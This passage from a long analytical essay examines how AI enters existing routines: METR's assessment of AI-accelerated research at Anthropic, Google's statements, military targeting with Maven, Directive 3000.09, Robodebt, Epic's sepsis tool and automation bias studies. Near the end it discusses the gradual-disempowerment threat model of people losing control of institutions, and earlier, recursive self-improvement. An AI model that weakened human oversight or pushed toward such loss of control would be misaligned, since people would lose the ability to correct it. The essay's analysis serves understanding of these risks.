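That lies between the scenario's multipliers for early 2026 and January 2027, so Anthropic would be roughly on schedule. But if the overall pace were 1.3 times the old one, m would be only 1.5, the scenario's figure for early 2026. If it were 3 times the old one, m would be 4.2. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that events are several months ahead of the scenario. METR's range is consistent with that, but also with a pace well behind the scenario.

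Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so their expectations probably didn't produce the result. Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the redactions cover its analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters most for a forecast. A doubling of research speed doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett's view that scarce chips will limit research, since their preferred estimate would allow research to run up to five times as fast.

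Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. A model can improve quickly at those tasks while getting better at judging ambiguous insurance claims no faster than before.

Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Progress meets the threshold when it reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, interprets it as showing that the company has already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). On either reading, AI is changing research at Anthropic much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades would suggest, although their forecast was about society as a whole.

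### Google's two statements

Google's accounts have been less consistent. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

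Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI helps the company's researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find faults, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own. Such help can be valuable without making the overall work much faster, as in Narayanan's account of programming. If AI halved the time for a third of the work, the company would work only 1.2 times as fast, and variation in test scores could easily hide that gain.

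Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but the number of releases measures how often a company ships products. These four also differed partly in how they traded speed for depth. Conditions may have changed in the weeks between the two statements. The October report is better evidence of conditions at the time because it addresses a defined question, whereas an executive in an interview is also promoting the company.

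Google's programming shows that a single measure can mislead. AI wrote 25% of the company's new code in October 2024 and 75% by the time The Decoder published *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers reviewed the code, and one complicated migration of old code went six times as fast as a year earlier. Yet Google found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole in October.

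Experts had already disagreed about such figures at a workshop in July 2025. Newman, Khan and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some saw the growing use of AI inside AI companies as a sign that fully automated research was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. METR's assessment supports the first view, and Google's October report supports the second. The two companies may differ in how well they use AI or in how they measure progress.

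### Cheaper redesign and scarcer checking

Johnston and colleagues suggest that agents make it easier to redesign work. Factory owners had to move walls and machines to benefit fully from electric motors, while a team can try a new way of working with agents for a week and drop it if it fails. Skills make successful experiments easier to copy. The share of active Codex users who used one rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June 2026. When a claims team writes its procedure into a skill, the next office can start from that file. Bresnahan and Greenstein found such knowledge hard to reuse in the 1990s. People still have to persuade the fraud unit to accept a new procedure and decide who is responsible for a wrong payment.

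Someone also has to check the agents' work. The OpenAI employees whose agents run for a combined 71 hours a day have perhaps eight hours to supervise them, which is about one hour for every nine hours of agent work. Some of that agent time is spent waiting for tests to run and needs no supervision. Still, a person can't review nine hours of work in one hour as closely as a clerk reads a letter. The median employee, with 2.5 hours of agent work a day, doesn't have this problem yet.

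GitHub developers in a study cited by Narayanan and Kapoor wrote far more code with agents but released only somewhat more software. Scientists may face a similar limit. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validating AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track whether people's ability to oversee AI research is keeping pace with its speed, because benchmarks don't show this.

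Agents therefore seem to make it easier to try a new arrangement and to make good checks more valuable. Demirer and colleagues' model suggests that firms will respond by having agents complete more steps before each check. That is safest in software, where automatic tests can do part of the checking. An insurer, for example, has no automatic test for whether a customer's pipe burst.

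## What armed forces have adopted

Armed forces follow procedures at least as fixed as an insurer's, but an army that keeps outdated methods can lose a war. In a 2010 book, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, explained why armed forces adopt some innovations and not others. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a state needs both the money to buy or build an innovation and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit.

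### Money and organisational change

Horowitz expected the two requirements to have different effects on who adopts.

| What the innovation demands | Likely adopters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Much money, less reorganisation | Rich states, including established powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Much money and much reorganisation | Very few states | Aircraft carriers |
| Little money, much reorganisation | New or flexible groups | Suicide bombing by armed groups |

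The United States spent about $2 billion developing its first atomic bombs, an enormous sum in the 1940s. The weapon was revolutionary, but its first use fitted an existing routine because aircrews dropped the bombs from B-29s, which were already in service, under commanders who already planned bombing raids.

Aircraft carriers required new skills as well as new ships. Pilots had to learn to land on a moving deck, deck crews had to refuel and rearm aircraft quickly, and admirals had to fight enemies they couldn't see from the bridge. Britain led the world in carriers in 1918, then left its naval aircraft under the air force for most of the next two decades and lost the lead. The American navy got its first carrier in 1922 and for years used carriers mainly in ways that fitted its existing routines, to scout for its battleships and protect them. It built its fleet around carriers only about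 twenty years later, after Japanese aircraft had crippled its battleships at Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

In the consultancy Scrum Inc.'s summary, Horowitz also noticed that great powers will spend huge sums on innovations that don't require them to rethink what they do. This resembles the insurer's preference for letter software, except that cost is not an obstacle for the great powers.

Horowitz measured a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, reasoning that older groups are more set in their ways. In an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli objected that management research doesn't support this measure, and that a group's size would be a better one. If researchers can't agree on what makes an organisation flexible, they can't easily predict which ones will adopt an innovation.

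Adoption also depends on need. Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons but relied on American protection instead, while Pakistan and North Korea built them despite being poor. Horowitz's theory allows for alliances as an alternative to adoption, which makes it harder to test, because a state without an innovation may lack either the capacity or the motive to adopt it. It is also easier to judge how much reorganisation an innovation demands after somebody has reorganised. Nuclear weapons eventually required submarine patrols, warning systems and elaborate controls on launch orders, so their place in the table depends on when they are judged.

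The theory still offers a useful prediction for AI, that organisational change should be the main limit on what armed forces do with it. Commercial companies pay for most of the development, so an armed force can get capable models without a programme like the Manhattan Project.

### Four military uses

The four questions that separated the insurer's letters from its settlements also work for military AI.

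| Question | Labelling images | Chat assistants for staff | Recommending targets | Guiding a drone's final approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs and outputs? | Yes: video in, labelled objects out | Yes: papers in, a draft out | Partly: the same intelligence in, many more targets out | Yes: the pilot's chosen target in, a strike out |
| Same person deciding? | Yes: the analyst | Yes: the member of staff | Yes on paper: the officer who orders the strike | Yes: the pilot |
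| Same check? | Mostly: the analyst reviews each label | Yes, if someone reads the draft | No, unless reviewers increase with the number of targets | No: the pilot may be unable to call off the attack |
| Same links to other units? | Yes | Yes | No: one system replaces several | Yes |

Armed forces first adopted AI for image analysis. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts with surveillance video, because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more than the available analysts could watch and some footage went unreviewed. For comparison, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2022 one analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day of images from the commercial satellite company Maxar. Maven's software marks vehicles, people and other objects, and an analyst confirms or rejects each label.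 Nobody reviews what the software misses, but that footage often went unwatched before Maven.

**Chat assistants** have spread fastest. The Pentagon had 80,000 AI users when it launched GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini (DefenseScoop, 2026). The platform had more than 1.2 million users by April (DefenseScoop, 2026) and 1.7 million by the end of August, when the department announced it was adding ChatGPT and Grok. The whole workforce, military and civilian, is about 3 million (Fortune, 2026). ChatGPT's military version is for unclassified documents in work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

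Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a typical use to an audience in June. He said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. By Fortune's account (2026), Congress required about 1,400 defence reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. If every one of them took 195 fewer hours, the department would save

1,400 × 195 = 273,000 hours a year,

or roughly 140 full-time jobs in a workforce of 3 million. Michael was promoting the platform, and most reports probably won't save that much. Even on the official's own figures, speeding up one step forty-fold barely changes the size of the organisation.

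The user numbers are limited evidence because they appear to count anyone who has used the platform at least once, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in. The department also counted hundreds of thousands of agents that staff had deployed on GenAI.mil within six months, but it did not show what authority those agents had.

**Target recommendation** grew out of image analysis. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines the labelled images with radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one digital map. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. An operator can select a target the AI has detected and see a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The operator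 can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps did so with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. That hundredfold difference is too large to attribute only to exercises being easier than war.

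The Pentagon's Maven system had over 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number has doubled every six months, which would mean about 80,000 by May 2026. The Pentagon raised Palantir's contract ceiling by $795 million in May 2025 because it expected demand to surge, officials told DefenseScoop (2025). On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. By then every American regional command used it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

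Maven is the clearest military support for the claim that AI spreads first where it fits existing routines, since it began with a single step of an analyst's work and later moved into the process that leads to a strike. It took six or seven years to reach the exercises and nine to reach heavy use in a large war, which is shorter than the decades forecast for civilian life.

**Drone guidance** software in Ukraine helps pilots hit targets despite Russian jamming, which often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres of an attack. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, and the drone keeps following it after the signal drops. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a crew would need an average of about 1.3 drones per hit instead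 of six or seven. These are estimates from people close to the fighting, and jamming varies by place and month. Still, a gain of that size without any change to the crew's work explains why units wanted the software.

Armed forces have sometimes handed decisions to machines from the start. Horowitz says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. The best-known examples are ship defences that fire at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. These systems removed a human decision decades before language models existed, but only in one confined task where the target is hard to mistake and the rest of the ship's routine stays the same.

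### Who decided in the war with Iran

During the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before the system existed, but gives no earlier count. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that a Palantir executive, Louis Mosley, called the system "instrumental" to the war effort. Anthropic's model Claude provided the system's language abilities, such as answering analysts' questions and suggesting courses of action. According to press reports, Claude was also used, through another Palantir system, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

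People formally made the decisions throughout. Analysts validate the labels that the AI produces, and an authorised user orders each strike. A day with 1,000 strikes doesn't prove that officers rushed, because staff usually prepare the targets for the opening of a planned campaign weeks or months ahead. Careful review is harder later in a war, when new targets appear faster than anyone planned for.

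### The same chain of command, more decisions

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS argues that the system can therefore speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour. An example shows when that is true. Suppose analysts need 100 minutes for each target, divided as Cukor described, the software cuts the gathering from 97 minutes to 7, and ten officers, each on a 12-hour shift, approve the strikes.

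| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Targets a day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Gathering data, per target | 97 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Analysis, per target | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Analysts' total time | 167 hours | 167 hours |
| Approving officer's time, per target | 72 minutes | 7.2 minutes |

The analysts handle ten times as many targets and study each one for as long as before. The approving officers never gathered data, so the software saves them little time, and they now have a tenth as long for each decision. On paper, the same people have the same authority as before.

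Commanders could restore the 72 minutes by appointing 100 approving officers. They could also approve whole classes of target in advance and keep individual review for strikes near homes or hospitals. Either redesign would require new training, new legal advice and new rules on responsibility. If commanders do nothing, reviews get shorter. The insurer's adjuster who goes from twelve figures a day to two hundred is in the same position, with less at stake.

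The software also influences which targets reach the officer and in what order, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Time is an imperfect measure of judgment, because a seven-minute review with more information on one screen could be better than a longer one based on printouts. But a review can be too short for any judgment. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers using a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed the account and described its systems as tools for analysts, who must make their own assessment. The report relied on anonymous officers, so it is better evidence that such quick approvals are possible than of how common they were.

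### Ukraine and the speed of redesign

Ukraine is the best test of whether war shortens the lag. In 2022 its units used small commercial drones mainly to find targets and correct artillery fire, a job that forward observers had done for a century. Crews then began flying explosive drones into vehicles and trenches. In February 2024, two years after the full-scale invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. By early 2025 small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed, according to Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. Ukraine also changed how it supplies its units. Crews upload video of their hits and earn points for confirmed ones, which they exchange for new drones.

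In Ukraine, drone uses that fitted the existing routine still came first, but redesign followed in about two years, compared with twenty for American carriers. Ukraine had unusual reasons to hurry, because it was short of artillery shells and soldiers and defeat would have been catastrophic. It could also experiment more easily. A crew learned within minutes whether a new method worked, and a failure cost hundreds of dollars, whereas a failed carrier experiment could mean losing a ship.

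Ukraine reorganised around remotely piloted drones, but AI played only a small part in that. Guidance software arrived later and fitted into the drone crews' new routine. The case strongly suggests that war can speed up reorganisation, but it is weak evidence that AI has prompted much of it so far. The length of the fighting also matters, because in a short war commanders have good reason to use the procedures their people already know.

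The United States started later and without the same pressure. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Each service will set up a matching command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). On 2 December Vincent reported on an *Internal Pentagon memo* (2026) that set near-term deadlines for firming up the new organisation. On Horowitz's theory, announcing a command is easier than changing whom the services recruit, how they train them and which careers lead to promotion.

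### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012 and was revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

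Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. Seven categories fall outside the directive entirely, including mines, cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems.

| Use | Position under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| Labelling images, drafting reports | Outside the directive |
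| Recommending targets to an officer | Probably outside; if part of a weapon, semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review |
| Drone that follows a target the pilot selected | Semi-autonomous, exempt from senior review |
| Supervised gun that defends a base against incoming drones | Autonomous, exempt from senior review |
| Drone that finds and attacks its own targets in an area | Needs senior approval twice |

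The Maven Smart System identifies targets and ranks weapons but doesn't fire anything, so it most naturally falls outside the directive. However, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing targets to an operator and prioritising them, so one could argue that targeting software becomes part of the weapon it directs. Testing requirements would then apply, but senior review still would not, as long as an operator selects the targets. Under the department's general AI principles, adopted in 2020, personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in any use of AI, but the principles don't include an approval procedure.

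Few weapons may have reached the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) quoted a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems in 2023. The exemptions cover much of what forces want. For example, the Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a gun that aims itself at drones, in July 2026, and it would probably be exempt as a supervised defence.

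On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth, warning against a revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment, and asking what would reduce those risks (Gallego, 2026). Officials and critics disagree on the definitions, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favoured updating rather than replacing them. All of this concerned autonomy in weapons, so a stricter definition of an autonomous weapon would not affect the ten officers and their 1,000 targets.

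Suppliers' contracts have set limits as well. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts. Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which obliged contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. Michael admitted that the department had depended on one AI vendor and that connecting another model to classified systems took a lot of work. An insurer could change suppliers much faster because it would not face the delay that military secrecy adds.

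### The American and Chinese statements

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to improve crisis communication between their armed forces, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

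Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, while the other covers only the launch of a "major military operation". The second version is much narrower, because one major operation can lead to thousands of individual strikes.

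China's account was broader and vaguer. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In that sentence, he was addressing the security risks of AI in general and didn't mention military decisions. Neither side has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). On the day of the meeting, Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

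Diplomats have argued for years over a similar phrase, "meaningful human control" of weapons. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that "meaningful" is too vague and proposes "mindful" control, based on deliberate, conscious judgment. Whether an officer met that standard would depend on how much time and attention the officer had. Bessent's wording sets no such condition, and an officer who approves a strike every seven minutes satisfies either version of it.

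## How AI in familiar routines causes harm

AI can cause harm in familiar routines even when the old checks remain in place. An officer who approves ten times as many strikes a day and a clerk who corrects an AI's letters both keep their formal authority, but one mistake can now reach far more people than before, and a supplier can install a poor tool in hundreds of organisations at once. The people responsible for catching errors may also get worse at it. Some researchers worry that many small substitutions of AI for human work, each harmless, could together leave people with little influence over their own institutions.

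### One rule and hundreds of thousands of debts

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It used simple automation, not frontier AI, and much of the process was old. The Department of Human Services had for years compared the incomes that people on benefits declared with those their employers reported to the tax office. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the most likely overpayments. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

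According to an overview by the royal commission into the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department began writing to people and telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the period and looked for fortnights in which the average was too high for the benefit paid. Officers had used averages before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight.

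Suppose a woman earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer reported A$19,500 for the whole year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that comes to A$750 in each fortnight when she was out of work. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar above A$150, a simplified rule, the software would conclude that the government had overpaid her by

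13 × 0.5 × (750 − 150) = A$3,900

The department could add a 10% penalty. She actually owed nothing.

Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have foreseen that it would use averages for most people. It also left the responsible team's telephone number out of its letters to force people online. Some debts went back five years, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

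By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files it had previously reviewed in a year, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The extra cases were also weaker, because staff had already been choosing the worst discrepancies to review. The New Daily (2023) reported that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

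For Robodebt, the answer is yes to two of the four questions that separated the insurer's letters from its settlements. Tax data still went in, debt notices still came out, and the links between agencies were much the same. But in most cases no officer decided or checked whether there was a debt. Officials nevertheless told Cabinet in their proposal that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income. Anyone who classified the scheme from that proposal would have grouped it with the insurer's letters.

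Dishonesty was also to blame. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The Ombudsman then concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme ran until late 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply. The government later cancelled the debts based on averages and repaid the money. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

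The rule would have been unjust even without software. An early version of the scheme, in which staff handled each case, also raised debts from employers' figures when people didn't reply. Automation determined how many people the rule reached before anyone stopped it. The same uniformity can help if someone is looking for faults, because a supplier that finds one in an AI model can correct every copy at once, whereas a department would have to retrain hundreds of officers.

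### Sepsis warnings inside the record system

Epic released the first version of its sepsis tool in 2018, and hospitals that already used its record system could add the tool easily. More than half of American hospitals used it, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Many hospitals install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

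In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The tool flagged 6,971 patients, or 18%, but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. When comparing a randomly chosen patient with sepsis to one without, the tool gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

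Doctors had already recognised most of the cases the tool caught. Among patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, the tool flagged only 183, or 7% of all sepsis patients. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which give little indication of when the illness began (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

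Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay as an example of why AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Its first version was a kind of regression, which fits their observation that high-stakes fields use old statistical methods. But the tool was already in wide use, and hospitals discovered its faults only after installing it, which counts against the idea that caution keeps unproven tools out of hospitals.

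Epic released an improved second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can adjust it using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, with the alert level set to catch 60% of cases.

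| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version of the sepsis tool was better at every site, but at least three in four of its warnings were still wrong. A hospital that wanted to catch cases up to 12 hours ahead would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case. The tool needs a blood count to give a reliable score, and at the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases developed before it could give one. The researchers didn't measure whether the warnings saved lives.

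Local testing would still matter with a better model. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

All four health systems replaced the old version with the new one without changing how staff responded. An improved tool can therefore enter an existing routine as easily as a faulty one. Yet in August 2025, when 731 hospitals were using the second version, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first, four years after Wong and colleagues reported its failures.

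### When the person checking trusts the machine

Doctors may ignore warnings that are usually wrong. They may also stop looking for mistakes in a tool that is usually right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A law can require a person to oversee an AI system, but it can't ensure that the person notices its errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors were given sound recommendations, and the other half were given recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted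 ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

| | Sound advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

If the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, the loss in the other three was about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score. The trial is small and compares bad advice with good advice. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

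*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (November 2026) compares people's accuracy with and without AI advice. On cases where the AI would mislead them, people doing a professional dermatology task were right 51.0% of the time without help and 43.9% of the time after seeing its advice. In a similar experiment in which non-experts judged art, accuracy on such cases fell from 51.2% to 34.0%. Participants who resisted bad advice about art also tended to score lower when the advice was good, so telling people to be more sceptical may do as much harm as good.

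Experience helps doctors resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
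|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both medical experiments contain far more errors than a hospital would accept from a real product. They measure how people respond to bad advice, and the harm in practice also depends on how often the advice is bad. Suppose good advice raises accuracy by g points and bad advice lowers it by l points. Then AI helps overall as long as the share of bad advice is below

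g / (g + l)

With the dermatology loss of 7.1 points and a hypothetical gain of 3, the limit is 3/10.1, or about 30%. Most products would fall under it, but the average doesn't show which patients got the wrong diagnosis because of the AI. Rare errors may also be harder to catch because people have had more time to learn to trust the AI.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied the review of rulings that courts make against people who don't respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers checked whether each case met the legal requirements, and on their own they did worse than the AI on every requirement. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes, and the gains from accepting its correct recommendations outweighed the losses from accepting wrong ones. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial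 with real patients, researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the AI's assessments and found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those who didn't.

What the AI displays also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check whether statements were true. The forms of help that led people to rely on the AI most helped most when it was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't improve. Only one design helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. It showed people the evidence the AI had gathered, alongside search results, but not the AI's verdict.

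### Many small substitutions

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power and without any single transformative advance. They say institutions serve people partly because of elections and consumer choice, but also because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so people can bargain by withholding their cooperation. If AI does more of the work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to consider their interests, even if everyone keeps the vote. These changes could also reinforce one another. For instance, companies that depend less on staff could use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws could make it easier to replace people elsewhere.

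At the insurer, an adjuster told to reject valid claims might refuse, complain to a regulator or talk to a newspaper. Managers who settle claims with AI don't need the adjuster's cooperation. One insurer's choice makes little difference to society, but it might matter a great deal if thousands of companies and government departments lost the people who could refuse. Robodebt is a small precedent, because it removed the officers who used to contact people before the department raised a debt. It is also a counterexample, because journalists, lawyers, voters and judges still had enough power to end the scheme and recover the money.

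*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence, which Kulveit and colleagues share with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has described a similar scenario. AI companies depend on the societies undergoing this change for money, electricity, chips and customers. If mass unemployment caused political unrest or a collapse in spending, AI investment might fall too. But an interruption wouldn't necessarily restore the influence people had already lost.

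Another response has been to make the scenario more specific. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a chain of events in which AI grows more capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford basic necessities. No single agent causes the outcome, so there is no one event to prevent. This version leaves out much of the original argument about politics and culture, but researchers can check its links. The link between AI use and job loss is still weak, since very few firms in the Census Bureau's survey had cut jobs because of AI.

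Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people and organisations will stay in control of AI, and that controlling it will make up a growing share of people's jobs. Whether people keep power depends on how well they do that work. An employee who is supposed to control AI but approves whatever it produces has little influence over the result.

Gradual disempowerment remains a hypothesis, with no documented case like Robodebt. Many steps separate using AI to draft letters from people losing political power, and people could intervene at many of them. The hypothesis matters for oversight because checking each use of AI separately wouldn't reveal the problem. For example, every insurer could pass an audit while the number of people able to object to its decisions fell.

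### A routine that AI improved

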